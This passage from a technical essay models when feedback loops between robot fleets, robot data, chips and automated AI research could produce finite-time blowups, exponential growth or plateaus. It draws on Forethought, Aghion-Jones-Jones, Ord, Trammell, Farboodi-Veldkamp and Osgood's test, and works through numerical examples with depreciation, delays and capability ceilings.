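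Moll and Imas's forecast for the 2030s conflicts with the simulated singularities at six and nine years if the automation in those simulations began now. It doesn't conflict with the eigenvalue test, which has no lags and doesn't predict when firms will automate their tasks. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. A reader could therefore accept both their forecast and the 13% threshold.

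### Forethought's odds for three AI loops

An earlier note from the research group Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), assigns probabilities to the separate loops once AI has taken over all the work of improving AI. For each loop, it estimates r, the number of times output doubles when the accumulated inputs double. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

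| Loop | Their view of r | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| AI designs better chips | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

Estimates of r for software, based on past efficiency gains, range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The note's preferred estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip design, the note starts from about 5, cuts it to 3 because thinking is only part of the cost of hardware research, and doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train better models. It then reduces the estimate to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and lowers it again, by an unstated amount, in deference to experts who think chips are close to fundamental limits.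 With that many adjustments, the 65% can't be much more than an informed guess.

The last row adds robots. If they can do all the work of building chip factories, this is the n = 1 case from the previous section. In that case r is about 1 before anything improves, and any improvement in robot technology raises r above the threshold.

The loops all run through AI labour, so the authors add the loops' r values together. They estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design combined and about 90% for all three loops.

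These combined odds are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one of the first two loops accelerates alone would be over 82%, and the chance that at least one of the three does would be over 96%, even without counting cases in which weak loops pass the threshold together. The paper's explanation is that the loops are likely to fail together. If extra computing power adds little intelligence, both chip loops are weak, and if extra intelligence adds little to research, all three are. This seems right, and it also applies to a robot company that counts on several loops as insurance against the failure of one, because its data and computing loops both depend on customers wanting more robots when the robots improve.

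The note is presented as rough, and its percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles. According to the note, including them would lower the chance of acceleration.

### Adding robot data

The model of Davidson and colleagues has no sector in which robots at work produce data. To add one, the matrix would need a row and a column for the fleet and another row and column for its data. It would also require estimates of how output and better hardware increase the fleet, how the fleet increases usable data, and how data improve the robots when computing power stays fixed.

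Cunningham and colleagues' extended model includes a data loop, but it assumes that data grow in proportion to output. For a robot fleet, that would mean setting a = 1. They found hardly any estimates of how much AI companies spend on data, and they leave adding a research sector for data to future work.

The last link is harder, because data may change the share of tasks that robots can do. Davidson and colleagues fix that share in their calibration, and the matrix entries depend on it. If robots learned new tasks from their own data, the share would rise and the entries would change, so a single eigenvalue would describe only the current state of the economy. Farboodi and colleagues let data widen the range of automated tasks, but their model covers the whole economy and has no separate sectors for chips and software.

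Robot data are also partly specific to the task that produced them. Farboodi and colleagues let data from one task help with similar ones, and they show that the economy eventually automates every task if a chain of such spillovers connects every pair of tasks. This can be slow. In one version, a core of closely related tasks produces plenty of data and improves quickly, while other tasks improve slowly because little of that data reaches them. A fleet that packs phones might have a strong feedback loop of its own but add almost nothing to the loops for construction or farming.

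A data sector's effect on the threshold depends on whether it feeds the other loops. If the illustrative loop of 0.48 ran through the same AI workers as the other loops, the other loops would have to supply only 0.52 instead of 1. By the rough sum, the share of tasks that AI must do would then fall from 13% to about 7%. If better robot data led only to more robots of the same kind, and those robots contributed nothing to chips, software or the rest of the economy, the threshold would stay at 13%.

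## Allowing for scrapped robots and outdated data

In the loops so far, robots never wear out, and most versions keep their recordings forever. Real robot arms fail, and old recordings lose value when the work changes. These losses usually slow a loop without moving it across the threshold, but in some cases they determine whether a fleet blows up or disappears.

### The critical fleet size

Suppose a fixed share δ of the robots fails each year, so that δ is 0.1 if the average robot lasts ten years. The single equation for the fleet becomes

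dN/dt = kN^m − δN

The fleet grows when kN^(m − 1), the number of new robots per existing robot, is larger than δ. If m is above one, this number rises with the fleet, and it equals δ at exactly one size:

N* = (δ/k)^(1/(m − 1))

A fleet slightly below the critical size builds fewer robots than it scraps. As it shrinks, each robot produces less, so the fleet shrinks faster and eventually dies out. A fleet slightly above the critical size grows, each robot produces more, and scrapping matters less and less until the fleet blows up.

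The constant k is hard to observe, but a company can count the robots it builds and scraps. The critical size is the present fleet multiplied by (robots scrapped per year / robots built per year)^(1/(m − 1)). If production starts at a share g of the fleet per year, and g is above δ, the blowup comes after

T = −ln(1 − δ/g) / ((m − 1)δ)

The table uses a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 5 and counts only recent data, so m is 1.2. Each fleet starts with 1,000 robots and scraps 10% a year.

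| Robots built per year at the start | Critical fleet size | Years to blowup | Years to blowup without scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,694 | never | 56 |
| 110 | 621 | 120 | 45 |
| 150 | 132 | 55 | 33 |
| 300 | 4 | 20 | 17 |

The first fleet dies out and the second blows up, but it would take a long time to notice. After ten years, the first has about 900 robots and the second has about 1,120.

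Estimates of the critical size are also sensitive to small errors when m is close to one. Scrapping 10% more robots raises the critical size by 10% at m = 2, but more than triples it at m = 1.08.

If m is below one, production per robot falls as the fleet grows, so the fleet approaches N* whether it starts above or below it. If m is exactly one, the fleet grows exponentially when k is larger than δ and shrinks exponentially when k is smaller.

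### Robots that wear out and data that last

A single equation hides the fact that the loop has two stocks, which may not wear out together. If robots fail but recordings stay useful, the equations are

dD/dt = N^a

dN/dt = D^(bc) N^n − δN

Here the data never decreases. If n is below one, production per robot rises without limit as the fleet shrinks, so production overtakes scrapping before the fleet reaches zero. Even a shrunken fleet keeps adding data, which raises the number of robots that production can sustain. There is therefore no critical fleet size, and the fleet blows up exactly when abc > 1 − n, as it would without scrapping.

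Suppose again that c = 5 and n = 0, and that a company with 1,000 robots builds 50 a year and scraps 100. In the single equation, that fleet would die out. If its data don't become outdated, and it initially adds 20% to its stock of recordings each year, the fleet falls to about 935 robots in just under three years and then starts to grow, though it takes more than a century to blow up.

Scrapping greatly slows growth below the threshold. With the illustrative product of 0.48, the fleet ends up close to the size at which scrapping cancels production, and that size is proportional to D^0.6. The fleet then grows as about t^1.15, compared with t^3.1 without scrapping, so a tenfold increase in elapsed time multiplies it by about 14 instead of 1,200.

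The next table shows how the outcome depends on which stock suffers losses when n is zero.

| Losses | Product 0.48 | Product 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | grows as t^3.1 | blows up |
| Robots only | grows as t^1.15 | blows up |
| Data only | grows as t^1.9 | blows up |
| Robots and data | levels off | blows up or dies out, depending on the start |

### The proof for capital and technology

Economists have the same result for an economy whose machines wear out. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled capital K and technology A that build each other up:

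dK/dt = A^σ K^α − δK

dA/dt = K^β A^φ

(The constants are left out here.) The exponent α is the share of tasks in producing goods that machines have taken over, and β is the same share for research. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Their condition for a blowup is

σβ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

If capital is the fleet and technology is the data, then α = n, β = a, σ = bc and φ = 0, and the condition becomes abc > 1 − n. The general condition doesn't require full automation, since any σ above one half is enough when α, β and φ are all one half.

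The published proof of the condition was wrong, although the condition itself is correct. The proof ignored depreciation to simplify the algebra and multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology together. Its last step was meant to show that the growth rate of technology rises at least as fast as some power of technology. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter marks that step as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof.

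Jones suspected that there was a simpler proof and put the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. Jones published the model's answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), adding "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" The proof first replaces K with K^(1 − α) and A with A^(1 − φ). Apart from depreciation, neither quantity then affects its own growth, which leaves the pair u′ = v^p and v′ = u^q, whose threshold is pq = 1. The proof then eliminates one of the two quantities, much as the conserved quantity did for fleet and data, and shows that the other grows at least as fast as a power of itself, with an exponent above one exactly when the condition holds.

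The proof covers depreciation in a closing remark. In the new units, depreciation removes a fixed percentage of capital, while the gain from technology rises as a power of technology and eventually outweighs this loss. The remark does not include the full comparison argument, but the one used for loops of three stocks works here too.

Davidson and colleagues extended the condition from one technology to a network of research sectors, replacing the single fraction with the eigenvalue test. In the two-stock model, depreciation is harmless because technology never decays and α is below one. A robot fleet might violate either requirement.

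### When data also go stale

Suppose a share ε of the data loses its value each year:

dD/dt = N^a − εD

A shrinking fleet now loses data as well as robots, so it can no longer count on its recordings to rescue it. With n = 0, both stocks stand still when the fleet is

N* = (δε^(bc))^(1/(abc − 1))

and the data are N^a/ε. If abc is above one, this balance point is unstable. A fleet with fewer robots and fewer data than this dies out, and one with more of both blows up. If a fleet has more of one and less of the other, the outcome depends on how much more and how much less.

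For a numerical example, suppose data goes stale at the rate accountants write it off. According to Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, accounting rules write data off over three years, like software, or at about 30% a year. A company with c = 5 has 1,000 robots, builds 150 and scraps 100 a year, and records just enough data to replace the 30% that goes stale. Its balance point is 132 robots and a fifth of its present data. The company is far above both, so it is heading for a blowup. If its data instead went stale at 50% a year, the balance point would be about 6,100 robots. With the same exponents and the same robots, the fleet would then grow for less than two years before shrinking and dying out.

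Farboodi and Veldkamp doubt that one rate suits all data. In their model, a company uses data to forecast something that keeps changing, and old data lose value because the target has moved. For a robot arm, the target might be the best way to grip the products that a customer currently sells. They derive the rate

data depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

where Ω is the company's stock of knowledge, defined as one divided by its average squared forecast error. The variance σ² measures how much the target shifts at random each year, and ρ measures how much of its present position carries over to the next year.

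With ρ = 1, a company for which σ²Ω is 0.25 loses 20% of its knowledge a year. A company with four times as much knowledge loses 50%, because precise knowledge of a moving target goes out of date faster. However much knowledge a company starts with, no more than 1/σ² remains a year later. A very large fleet would therefore depend almost entirely on its latest recordings, even if it had kept every recording since its first robot.

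A rearranged production line or a different range of meals can make a site's recordings stale, just as new trays can. New hardware could be worse, because recordings from a two-fingered gripper may be of little use for learning to control a hand, and moving a camera changes every image the model receives.

A hardware change also makes data stale all at once. Suppose the same company, whose data otherwise depreciate by 30% a year, brings out a new arm that makes all its old recordings useless. Production in the model drops to zero and recovers as new data arrive. The fleet falls by about a fifth over five years, to roughly 800 robots, then grows again and eventually blows up. But if the company made such a change every three years, the fleet would shrink by at least 18% between redesigns and die out. Keeping cameras and grippers compatible with old recordings may therefore help a company more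 than collecting data slightly faster.

A small robot company can try to get past the balance point by renting out arms below cost or buying recordings from others. Farboodi and Veldkamp describe a similar problem for small firms, in which a firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little data. In their model, some firms sell at a loss at first because each sale also brings in data. Their paper compares this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days. A robot company's subsidy only has to last until the fleet and its data are past the balance point, but if the product of the exponents is below one, there is no such point.

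*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) finds a related trap in a model of how economies acquire the capabilities they need for different activities. Capability stocks in the model have a ceiling, so strong feedback can't produce a blowup. In the most demanding activities, an economy that starts below an unstable threshold loses the capability, and one that starts above it settles at a stable level. If depreciation is high enough, neither level exists and the economy loses the capability wherever it starts. A robot fleet with limited room to grow could have the same problem, since its critical size might be larger than its market can support.

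### Self-building fleets that wear out too soon

The other exception arises at n = 1, when production is proportional to the fleet. Without scrapping, any lasting gain from data was enough for a blowup in this case. With scrapping, the fleet's percentage growth rate is D^(bc) − δ. Production per robot no longer rises as the fleet shrinks, so only better data can stop a decline, and a shrinking fleet may not last long enough to collect it.

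Suppose the illustrative fleet (a = 0.8, b = 0.3, c = 2) builds itself. Each robot lasts five years on average but builds a tenth of a robot a year, so it produces half a replacement before it fails. Production per robot rises as D^0.6, so the company needs about 3.2 times its present data before its robots can replace themselves.

Dividing the fleet equation by the data equation shows whether the fleet collects enough data for its robots to replace themselves before it dies out. If the fleet at first adds 5% a year to its initial stock of data, it shrinks to nothing by the time that stock has grown 80%. If it adds 10% a year, the fleet falls to 13% of its original size, but by then its robots can replace themselves, and it recovers and blows up. The threshold for recovery is just above 8%. The recordings last forever in both cases, so lasting data guarantee a recovery only when n is below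 one.

This danger applies to robots that are still poor builders. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that this estimate already allows for equipment wearing out, so the machines in that economy would replace themselves long before they failed.

### The plateau when the product is below one

When n = 0, if both stocks have losses and the loop product is below one, the balance point is stable. A fleet below it grows and a fleet above it shrinks, so the starting size affects only how long the fleet takes to settle.

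Suppose a company with the illustrative product of 0.48 has 1,000 robots. At first, it builds 300 robots a year and records new data equal to 60% of its stock. Each year, it scraps 10% of its fleet and 30% of its data goes stale. The fleet initially grows by 20% a year but levels off at about 18,400 robots.

Doubling the life of the robots would raise the plateau to about 70,000, whereas doubling the life of the data would raise it only to about 41,000. Longer-lasting robots increase the fleet directly, but longer-lasting data increase it only by improving capability, and that improvement is small because b = 0.3. At the original plateau, data keep coming in and the factory still builds 1,840 robots a year, but each one replaces a scrapped robot.

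## Allowing for the time each round takes

In the equations so far, robots, recordings and factories respond to one another instantly. In practice, today's recordings affect production only after engineers have trained a model on them, customers have ordered more robots and a factory has built those robots. If this always takes at least some fixed time, however short, the fleet can't become infinite at a finite date, whatever the exponents are.

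### Why a fixed delay rules out a blowup

Suppose each round takes exactly one year, so that production today depends on the fleet of a year ago:

dN/dt = k[N(t − 1)]^m

In the first year, production depends only on the previous year's fleet, which was finite, so factories build a finite number of robots. Second-year production depends on the first-year fleet, which is therefore also finite. The same reasoning shows that the fleet stays finite in every later year, whether m is 2 or 100. It holds wherever in the loop the delay occurs, provided no path around the loop bypasses the delay.

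Ord reaches the same conclusion with a difference equation, which moves ahead one whole round at a time:

fleet after the round = N + f(N)

Here f(N) is the number of robots the round adds. With a fixed round time, the fleet cannot reach infinity by any date, because that would take either infinitely many rounds before then or a single round that added infinitely many robots.

The fleet with m = 2 in the first section started with 1,000 robots and blew up after four years. With the same k but yearly rounds, it has only about 3,650 robots after four years. It has 3.2 million after eight years and 2.6 billion after nine. This fleet stays finite forever, but it would still run out of floor space and customers within a decade.

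The fleet grows roughly as e raised to an exponential, as in Kendiukhov's example of A ln A. Continuous equations rarely produce growth that outpaces every exponential without blowing up, but Ord finds that a strong loop normally produces it once rounds have a minimum length.

### Rounds that get shorter

Rounds may take less time as technology improves. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time and proves that a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, because otherwise only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date. The gains from all the rounds must also add up to infinity, or the quantity would never pass a certain level.

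A large surplus on one condition can't make up for a small shortfall on the other, as Ord shows with two examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no limit, so A never reaches infinity. In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains add up without limit and the times add up to about 100.6 years, so A reaches infinity in that time.

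The examples also show that the distinction can matter little in practice. In the first, A stays finite but reaches its 620-digit value in just over two years. In the second, A takes more than 12,000 rounds, or about nine and a half years, to rise by 10.

### Generation time and doubling time

Doubling time can't replace generation time in Ord's theorem, because it depends on both how long a round takes and how much the quantity grows in that round. A loop that doubles its quantity in each one-second round has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in each two-second round.

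In the fleet with m = 2 and yearly rounds, the doubling time falls from about three years in the first round to about five weeks in the ninth. This would look much like hyperbolic growth, even though every round still takes a year.

In a power-law blowup, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With a fixed delay, that fraction rises towards one, and the doubling times eventually fall roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The hundredth doubling, for example, takes about half as long as the fiftieth. The sum of these times is infinite.

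### How long a robot round takes

One round can involve six stages. In the table, the times for collecting data and validating come from the phone-packaging run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The three months for training a leading AI model come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and the factory times come from Denain and Rivière. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, published the figures on software releases and robot production.

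| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | one working day with 96 robots |
| Training | hours to update an existing model, about three months for a new leading AI model |
| Validating | about three hours for 120 trials on two robots |
| Releasing software | over the air, to the whole fleet at once |
| Building a factory | 6–12 months in China, two years or more in most Western countries |
| Building robots | one an hour, after a ramp-up of almost four months |

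A fast round improves the robots already in service by collecting data, then training, validating and releasing software, and it can take just a day or two. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 robots practise eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries, and updated the robots' shared model as they worked. A few hours of practice was typically enough, and the average success rate reached 95%. Companies that collect a batch of data and train on it before deploying the result adapt more slowly.

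More robots can shorten this round. In *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training robots on the job, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach a target success rate and four robots took 71.7 minutes. If each further quadrupling of the number of robots cut the time by the same proportion, a thousand robots would need only about two minutes. That is less than the 3.2 minutes a typical phone-packaging attempt takes, so the trend can't continue that far.

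Updating the model too often can also lower the success rate. With 16 robots packaging phones, a new model every 500 training steps led to 86.7% success, compared with 75% for a new model every 100 steps. At 100 steps, the robots may have gathered too little experience with each version.

The fast round adds no robots, however short it becomes, so N cannot blow up without a slow round, in which factories build more robots.

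Denain and Rivière base their best case of 6–9 months on Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6–10 months. A company can also speed up a line it already has until the line reaches capacity, as Figure did when it raised output from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

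A round may take longer for a new product, such as Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla broke ground on an Optimus factory in Texas in late March 2026, had nearly finished the main frame by September and plans to start production in 2027, according to *特斯拉得州机器人工厂主结构接近完工 稳步推进2027年量产计划* (2026) from the Chinese news service 财联社. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reported in October that a line in Fremont had started. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. The ramp-up would therefore take about a year, or almost two if volume production in Fremont began in January 2026, as 财联社 reports. With construction included, a slow round of two or three years seems realistic.

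### When growth per round approaches 100%

A delay matters when the fleet grows a lot during one round, because production then reflects a much smaller fleet than the present one. If the fleet grows at rate g and a round takes τ years, the fleet one round ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). Production is therefore proportional to N^m e^(−mgτ). Dividing by N gives the growth rate, which changes over time according to

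dg/dt = (m − 1)g² / (1 + mgτ)

This approximation assumes that growth rates change little within a round. Without a delay, the denominator is 1. When m is close to 1, the delay reduces the acceleration by about a tenth if the fleet grows by 10% per round, and by about half if it grows by 100%.

Suppose m is 1.05, a round takes one year and growth starts at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Without the delay, the fleet's growth rate would reach 100% a year in year 20, and the fleet would blow up after 40 years. A later section derives the formula for the blow-up time. The table compares this path with the delayed one.

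| Year | Growth rate, no delay | Fleet has grown, no delay | Growth rate, one-year round | Fleet has grown, one-year round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 315-fold | 59% | 230-fold |
| 20 | 100% | 1 million-fold | 72% | 165,000-fold |
| 30 | 200% | 1.1 trillion-fold | 90% | 530 million-fold |
| 40 | infinite | infinite | 116% | 14 trillion-fold |

The continuous equation overstates the fleet by a factor of six in year 20 and about 2,000 in year 30, so growth of 100% per round is a reasonable point at which to stop trusting the equation. With a three-month round, the fleet would reach that point in year 35. With a two-year round, it would be at that point from the start. But even with the delay, a company that began with 1,000 robots would need customers for 165 million by year 20, so some other limit would probably stop its growth first.

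Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoids was doubling every six months between 2022 and 2025, production of four-legged robots every ten months, and production of robot arms about every eight years. With a one-year round, these are continuous growth rates of about 140%, 83% and 8% per round. If the data loop drove this growth, the delay would already matter a great deal for humanoids and hardly at all for arms. The loop probably doesn't drive the growth in humanoids, because most buyers want them for research or marketing. A company can also expand with investors' money without waiting for a round to finish.

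### Whether overlapping rounds restore the blowup

One objection is that rounds overlap. 财联社 reports that, before the Texas factory is in full production, Tesla will use this year's Fremont robots mainly to collect data for improving the software. Overlap can also save a lot of time within the fast round. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot worked at its own pace while training continued. When the researchers replayed the day's timings as if every update had waited for all the robots, they found that the fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts.

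This kind of overlap doesn't remove the delay. In the delayed equation, factories already build robots continuously, but each new robot still affects production only a year later. A blowup requires some of the effect to arrive with no minimum delay. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study growth that depends on a weighted sum of all past states:

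dx/dt = ∫ w(t − s) f(x(s)) ds

The integral runs from the start to the present, and the weight w sets how strongly the state at each delay affects current growth. If f grows as x raised to a power greater than one, x blows up in finite time for any continuous, positive weights, even if the weight at zero delay is very small. With constant weights, this is the base system with bc = 1.

The disagreement is therefore about the quickest path through the loop. If the quickest recording takes a day to affect production, the weight is zero for delays under a day, and the year-by-year argument works with days in place of years. But quick paths matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose a tenth of the effect arrives after a month and the rest after a year, with m still 1.05. Once the fleet is growing at 500% a year, the quick tenth accounts for more than nine-tenths of production, because the fleet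 was so much smaller a year ago.

Rounds can also get shorter. If the first took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into ten years. But the 57th round would have to take less than a day. Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. If they stop shrinking and each still adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, at a faster rate than before the rounds got shorter.

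Forethought expects companies to try to shorten the delays directly, for example by inventing faster ways to build chip factories, which now takes years. But according to its note on the industrial explosion, doubling the robot population in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than today. Forethought expects that to be very expensive and probably to require much better technology.

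### Work that cannot be done in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, argues that there are limits to how much extra workers can shorten a round by doing more things at once. Adding an identical factory doubles the number of robots made, but an identical research team would only repeat the first team's ideas. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

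Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology.

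In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve once AI has automated research. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the explosion happens as in the usual models. If they fall behind research effort but still improve faster than the technology the researchers are working on, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it indefinitely. Better tools can therefore keep raising this limit, whereas a fixed minimum generation time rules out a blowup. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, and says hardly anyone has studied how well research can run in parallel.

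Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. The comparison of fleet sizes in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is close to a robot version of that test. When the robots learned from human corrections, larger fleets eventually stopped helping on phone charging and phone packaging, and made results worse on stool assembly. One possible reason is that people couldn't supervise so many robots. When the robots learned from their own successful attempts, success generally kept rising with fleet size, although people still had to label each attempt and reset the workspace.

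Testing can also run partly in parallel. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 could finish those in three attempts each. Tests for wear can't be split among robots this way, because a joint that fails after thousands of movements has to make thousands of movements first. Figure makes every new robot squat, lift and jog through thousands of cycles before approving it, and a larger fleet doesn't shorten any robot's test.

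## Checking whether the returns last

The product condition assumes that every exponent stays the same however large the fleet grows. If doubling the data makes robots 23% more capable today, it must still do so when the company has a million times as much data. Measurements can't support this assumption, because they cover only fleets that exist. A more general test works for any relation between a fleet's size and its growth, not just power laws.

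### Osgood's test

Suppose a fleet of N robots gains f(N) robots a year, where f can be any positive, continuous function. At that size, one more robot takes 1/f(N) years. Adding up these times over all sizes, from the starting fleet N₀ upwards, gives

T = ∫ dN/f(N), from N₀ to infinity

If T is finite, the fleet reaches infinity after T years. If the integral diverges, the fleet stays finite at every date. W. F. Osgood published this test in 1898, and *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) gives a short modern statement of it. Ord derives the same integral for AI systems.

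For f = N, the time to reach size N rises as log N, which has no limit, so growth is exponential and never blows up. For f = N log N, the time rises as log(log N), which also has no limit, although it increases extremely slowly. For f = N^1.05, the time approaches a limit of 20/N₀^0.05, so growth blows up in finite time.

The difference is easier to see in the time each tenfold increase takes. With f = N, that time is constant. With f = N log N, going from a thousand robots to a million takes as long as going from a million to a trillion. With f = N^1.05, each tenfold increase takes 11% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period.

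In the next table, each fleet starts with 1,000 robots and initially grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year. The entries are years from the start.

| Fleet size reached | f = N | f = N log N | f = N^1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 39 | 22 | 29 |
| 10^30 | 178 | 45 | 55 |
| 10^60 | 375 | 59 | 57 |
| Infinity | never | never | 57 |

The fleet with f = N log N never blows up, yet it stays larger than the one that does until both have about 10^54 robots, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The result of Osgood's test depends only on how f behaves at sizes no fleet will ever reach. For planning, it is more useful to stop the integral at a realistic size, such as a billion robots, which gives the time the fleet takes to reach that size.

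Ord also points out that f can rise slowly, or even fall, over part of the range without changing whether the fleet blows up in finite time, as long as f stays above zero. A weak stretch only makes growth take longer. But if f drops to zero at some size, the fleet stops growing there.

Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend the test to equations whose pace changes over time, as in the earlier loop whose constants fell by 10% a year. The fleet then blows up only if the pace, added up over all future years, exceeds the integral. An outside supply can cause a blow-up even when this total is too small. In one of their examples, the pace adds up to 1 and the integral is 2, but an exponentially growing outside supply still makes the quantity blow up.

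### When capability rises with the logarithm of data

Suppose that every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount to capability, so that capability is the logarithm of data. Suppose also that the fleet builds itself (n = 1), with each robot building others at a rate proportional to its capability. In suitable units,

dN/dt = N log D

dD/dt = N

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dD = log D, and integrating gives N = D log D − D + E, where E is a constant. Once D is large, the first term dominates, so

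dD/dt ≈ D log D

This is the middle column of the table with data in place of robots. Dividing by D shows that log D grows at a rate equal to its own value, so it grows exponentially. The data and the fleet therefore both grow as e raised to an exponential, which is called double-exponential growth.

In *Double thresholds for blowup and global existence of the solution*, An and Song (2026) extend Osgood's test to two quantities that drive each other. One of their examples is the pair u′ = e^v and v′ = ln u, which is this robot loop with u as the data and v as the logarithm of the fleet. They prove that the solution never blows up and grows at most double exponentially.

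Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the data adds two percentage points to the fleet's yearly growth rate, and that the data initially grow at 30% a year. The growth rate of the data then doubles every 24 years. The fleet grows at about 33% a year at first, 63% after 24 years and 123% after 48 years. By then the fleet is 140 trillion times its original size, so knowing that the equation never reaches infinity would be of little use to an actual company.

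Logarithmic returns do not always prevent a blowup. The example assumed that production per robot is proportional to capability, which means c = 1. For other values of c, the same steps give dD/dt ≈ D(log D)^c, and by Osgood's test the solution blows up whenever c is above 1. With the illustrative c = 2 and the same starting growth, the fleet reaches infinity after about 70 years. To rule out a blowup, someone who argues that robot learning has only logarithmic returns still has to say how strongly production responds to capability on the same measure.

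The result also holds only if n is 1. If n is 0.5, a fleet with logarithmic returns grows only slightly faster than the square of time, and if n is 0, it grows only slightly faster than linearly.

Ord considers growth of the form A log A plausible when the two factors have separate causes. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others' work spills over. In the robot loop, N is the number of builders and log D is the skill of each. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But this form is a narrow case, and growth can easily stop following it if improvements get harder to find.

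### A ceiling on capability

Capability may also stop rising. A robot arm that never drops anything and keeps up with the fastest conveyor belt has little left to learn about that job. As capability approaches its ceiling, b falls to zero, which makes the loop product zero too, so the fleet's effective exponent falls to n.

If the fleet builds itself, growth settles at a fixed exponential rate once capability stops rising. For example, if the fleet starts out growing by 10% a year, capability can at most triple, and c is 2, production per robot can rise ninefold, which raises growth to 90% a year. If n is zero, the factory ends up building the same number of robots every year. A blowup would need n above 1. This could happen if experience keeps making robots cheaper, but materials have a minimum cost, which would eventually end that too.

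Exponential growth can't continue forever either, because a fleet runs out of metals or places to work. If there is room for only K robots, growth becomes logistic, following the S-curve from the first section. The local exponent is the percentage by which f(N) rises when a fleet of a given size grows by 1%. It is 0.99 when the fleet is at 1% of K, 0.89 at 10% and 0.67 at 25%. It reaches zero at half of K, and beyond that each additional robot slows the fleet's growth.

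### Why better forecasts have a limit

Farboodi and Veldkamp give an economic reason to expect a ceiling. In their model, firms use data only to forecast. Each firm picks a production technique, and the quality of its product falls with the squared distance between that technique and the best one. The best technique has a part that drifts over time, which data help to predict, and a random part that nobody can predict. Data are a by-product of output, so a firm that produces twice as much collects twice as much data. The model leaves out every other source of technical progress, and firms have diminishing returns to capital.

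In the simplest version, quality equals a constant minus the average squared error. The table uses an invented value of 0.9 for the constant after subtracting the unpredictable part of the error. Knowledge is one divided by the squared error that data can reduce. The last column shows the percentage rise in quality from 1% more knowledge.

| Knowledge | Quality | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
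| 4 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Returns are increasing in the first row but have almost vanished by the last, because an error can't fall below zero. Anyone who measured this exponent at a young company and assumed it stayed constant would predict a blowup that can't happen in the model.

A firm with better products makes more of them and so collects more data, which strengthens the early rise. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a single firm's stock of knowledge can follow an S-curve, with growth that speeds up at first and then slows down. They assume that all other firms have already stopped growing, that handling new data costs little and that the product sells for a high enough price. With other parameters, returns diminish from the start.

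When all firms in the simulated economy start with little data and grow together, growth also slows from the start. Good products are scarce at first and sell for high prices, so firms produce a lot early on. Prices fall as quality improves, and a company that enters later faces low prices and takes longer to grow. If one robot company's growth accelerates, that is therefore poor evidence that the whole industry's growth will.

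Growth in this model can continue indefinitely only if perfect forecasts would make infinite output possible and nothing that matters for production is truly random. Farboodi and Veldkamp find the first condition implausible. They argue that people who knew everything about tomorrow could produce today only what they would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount.

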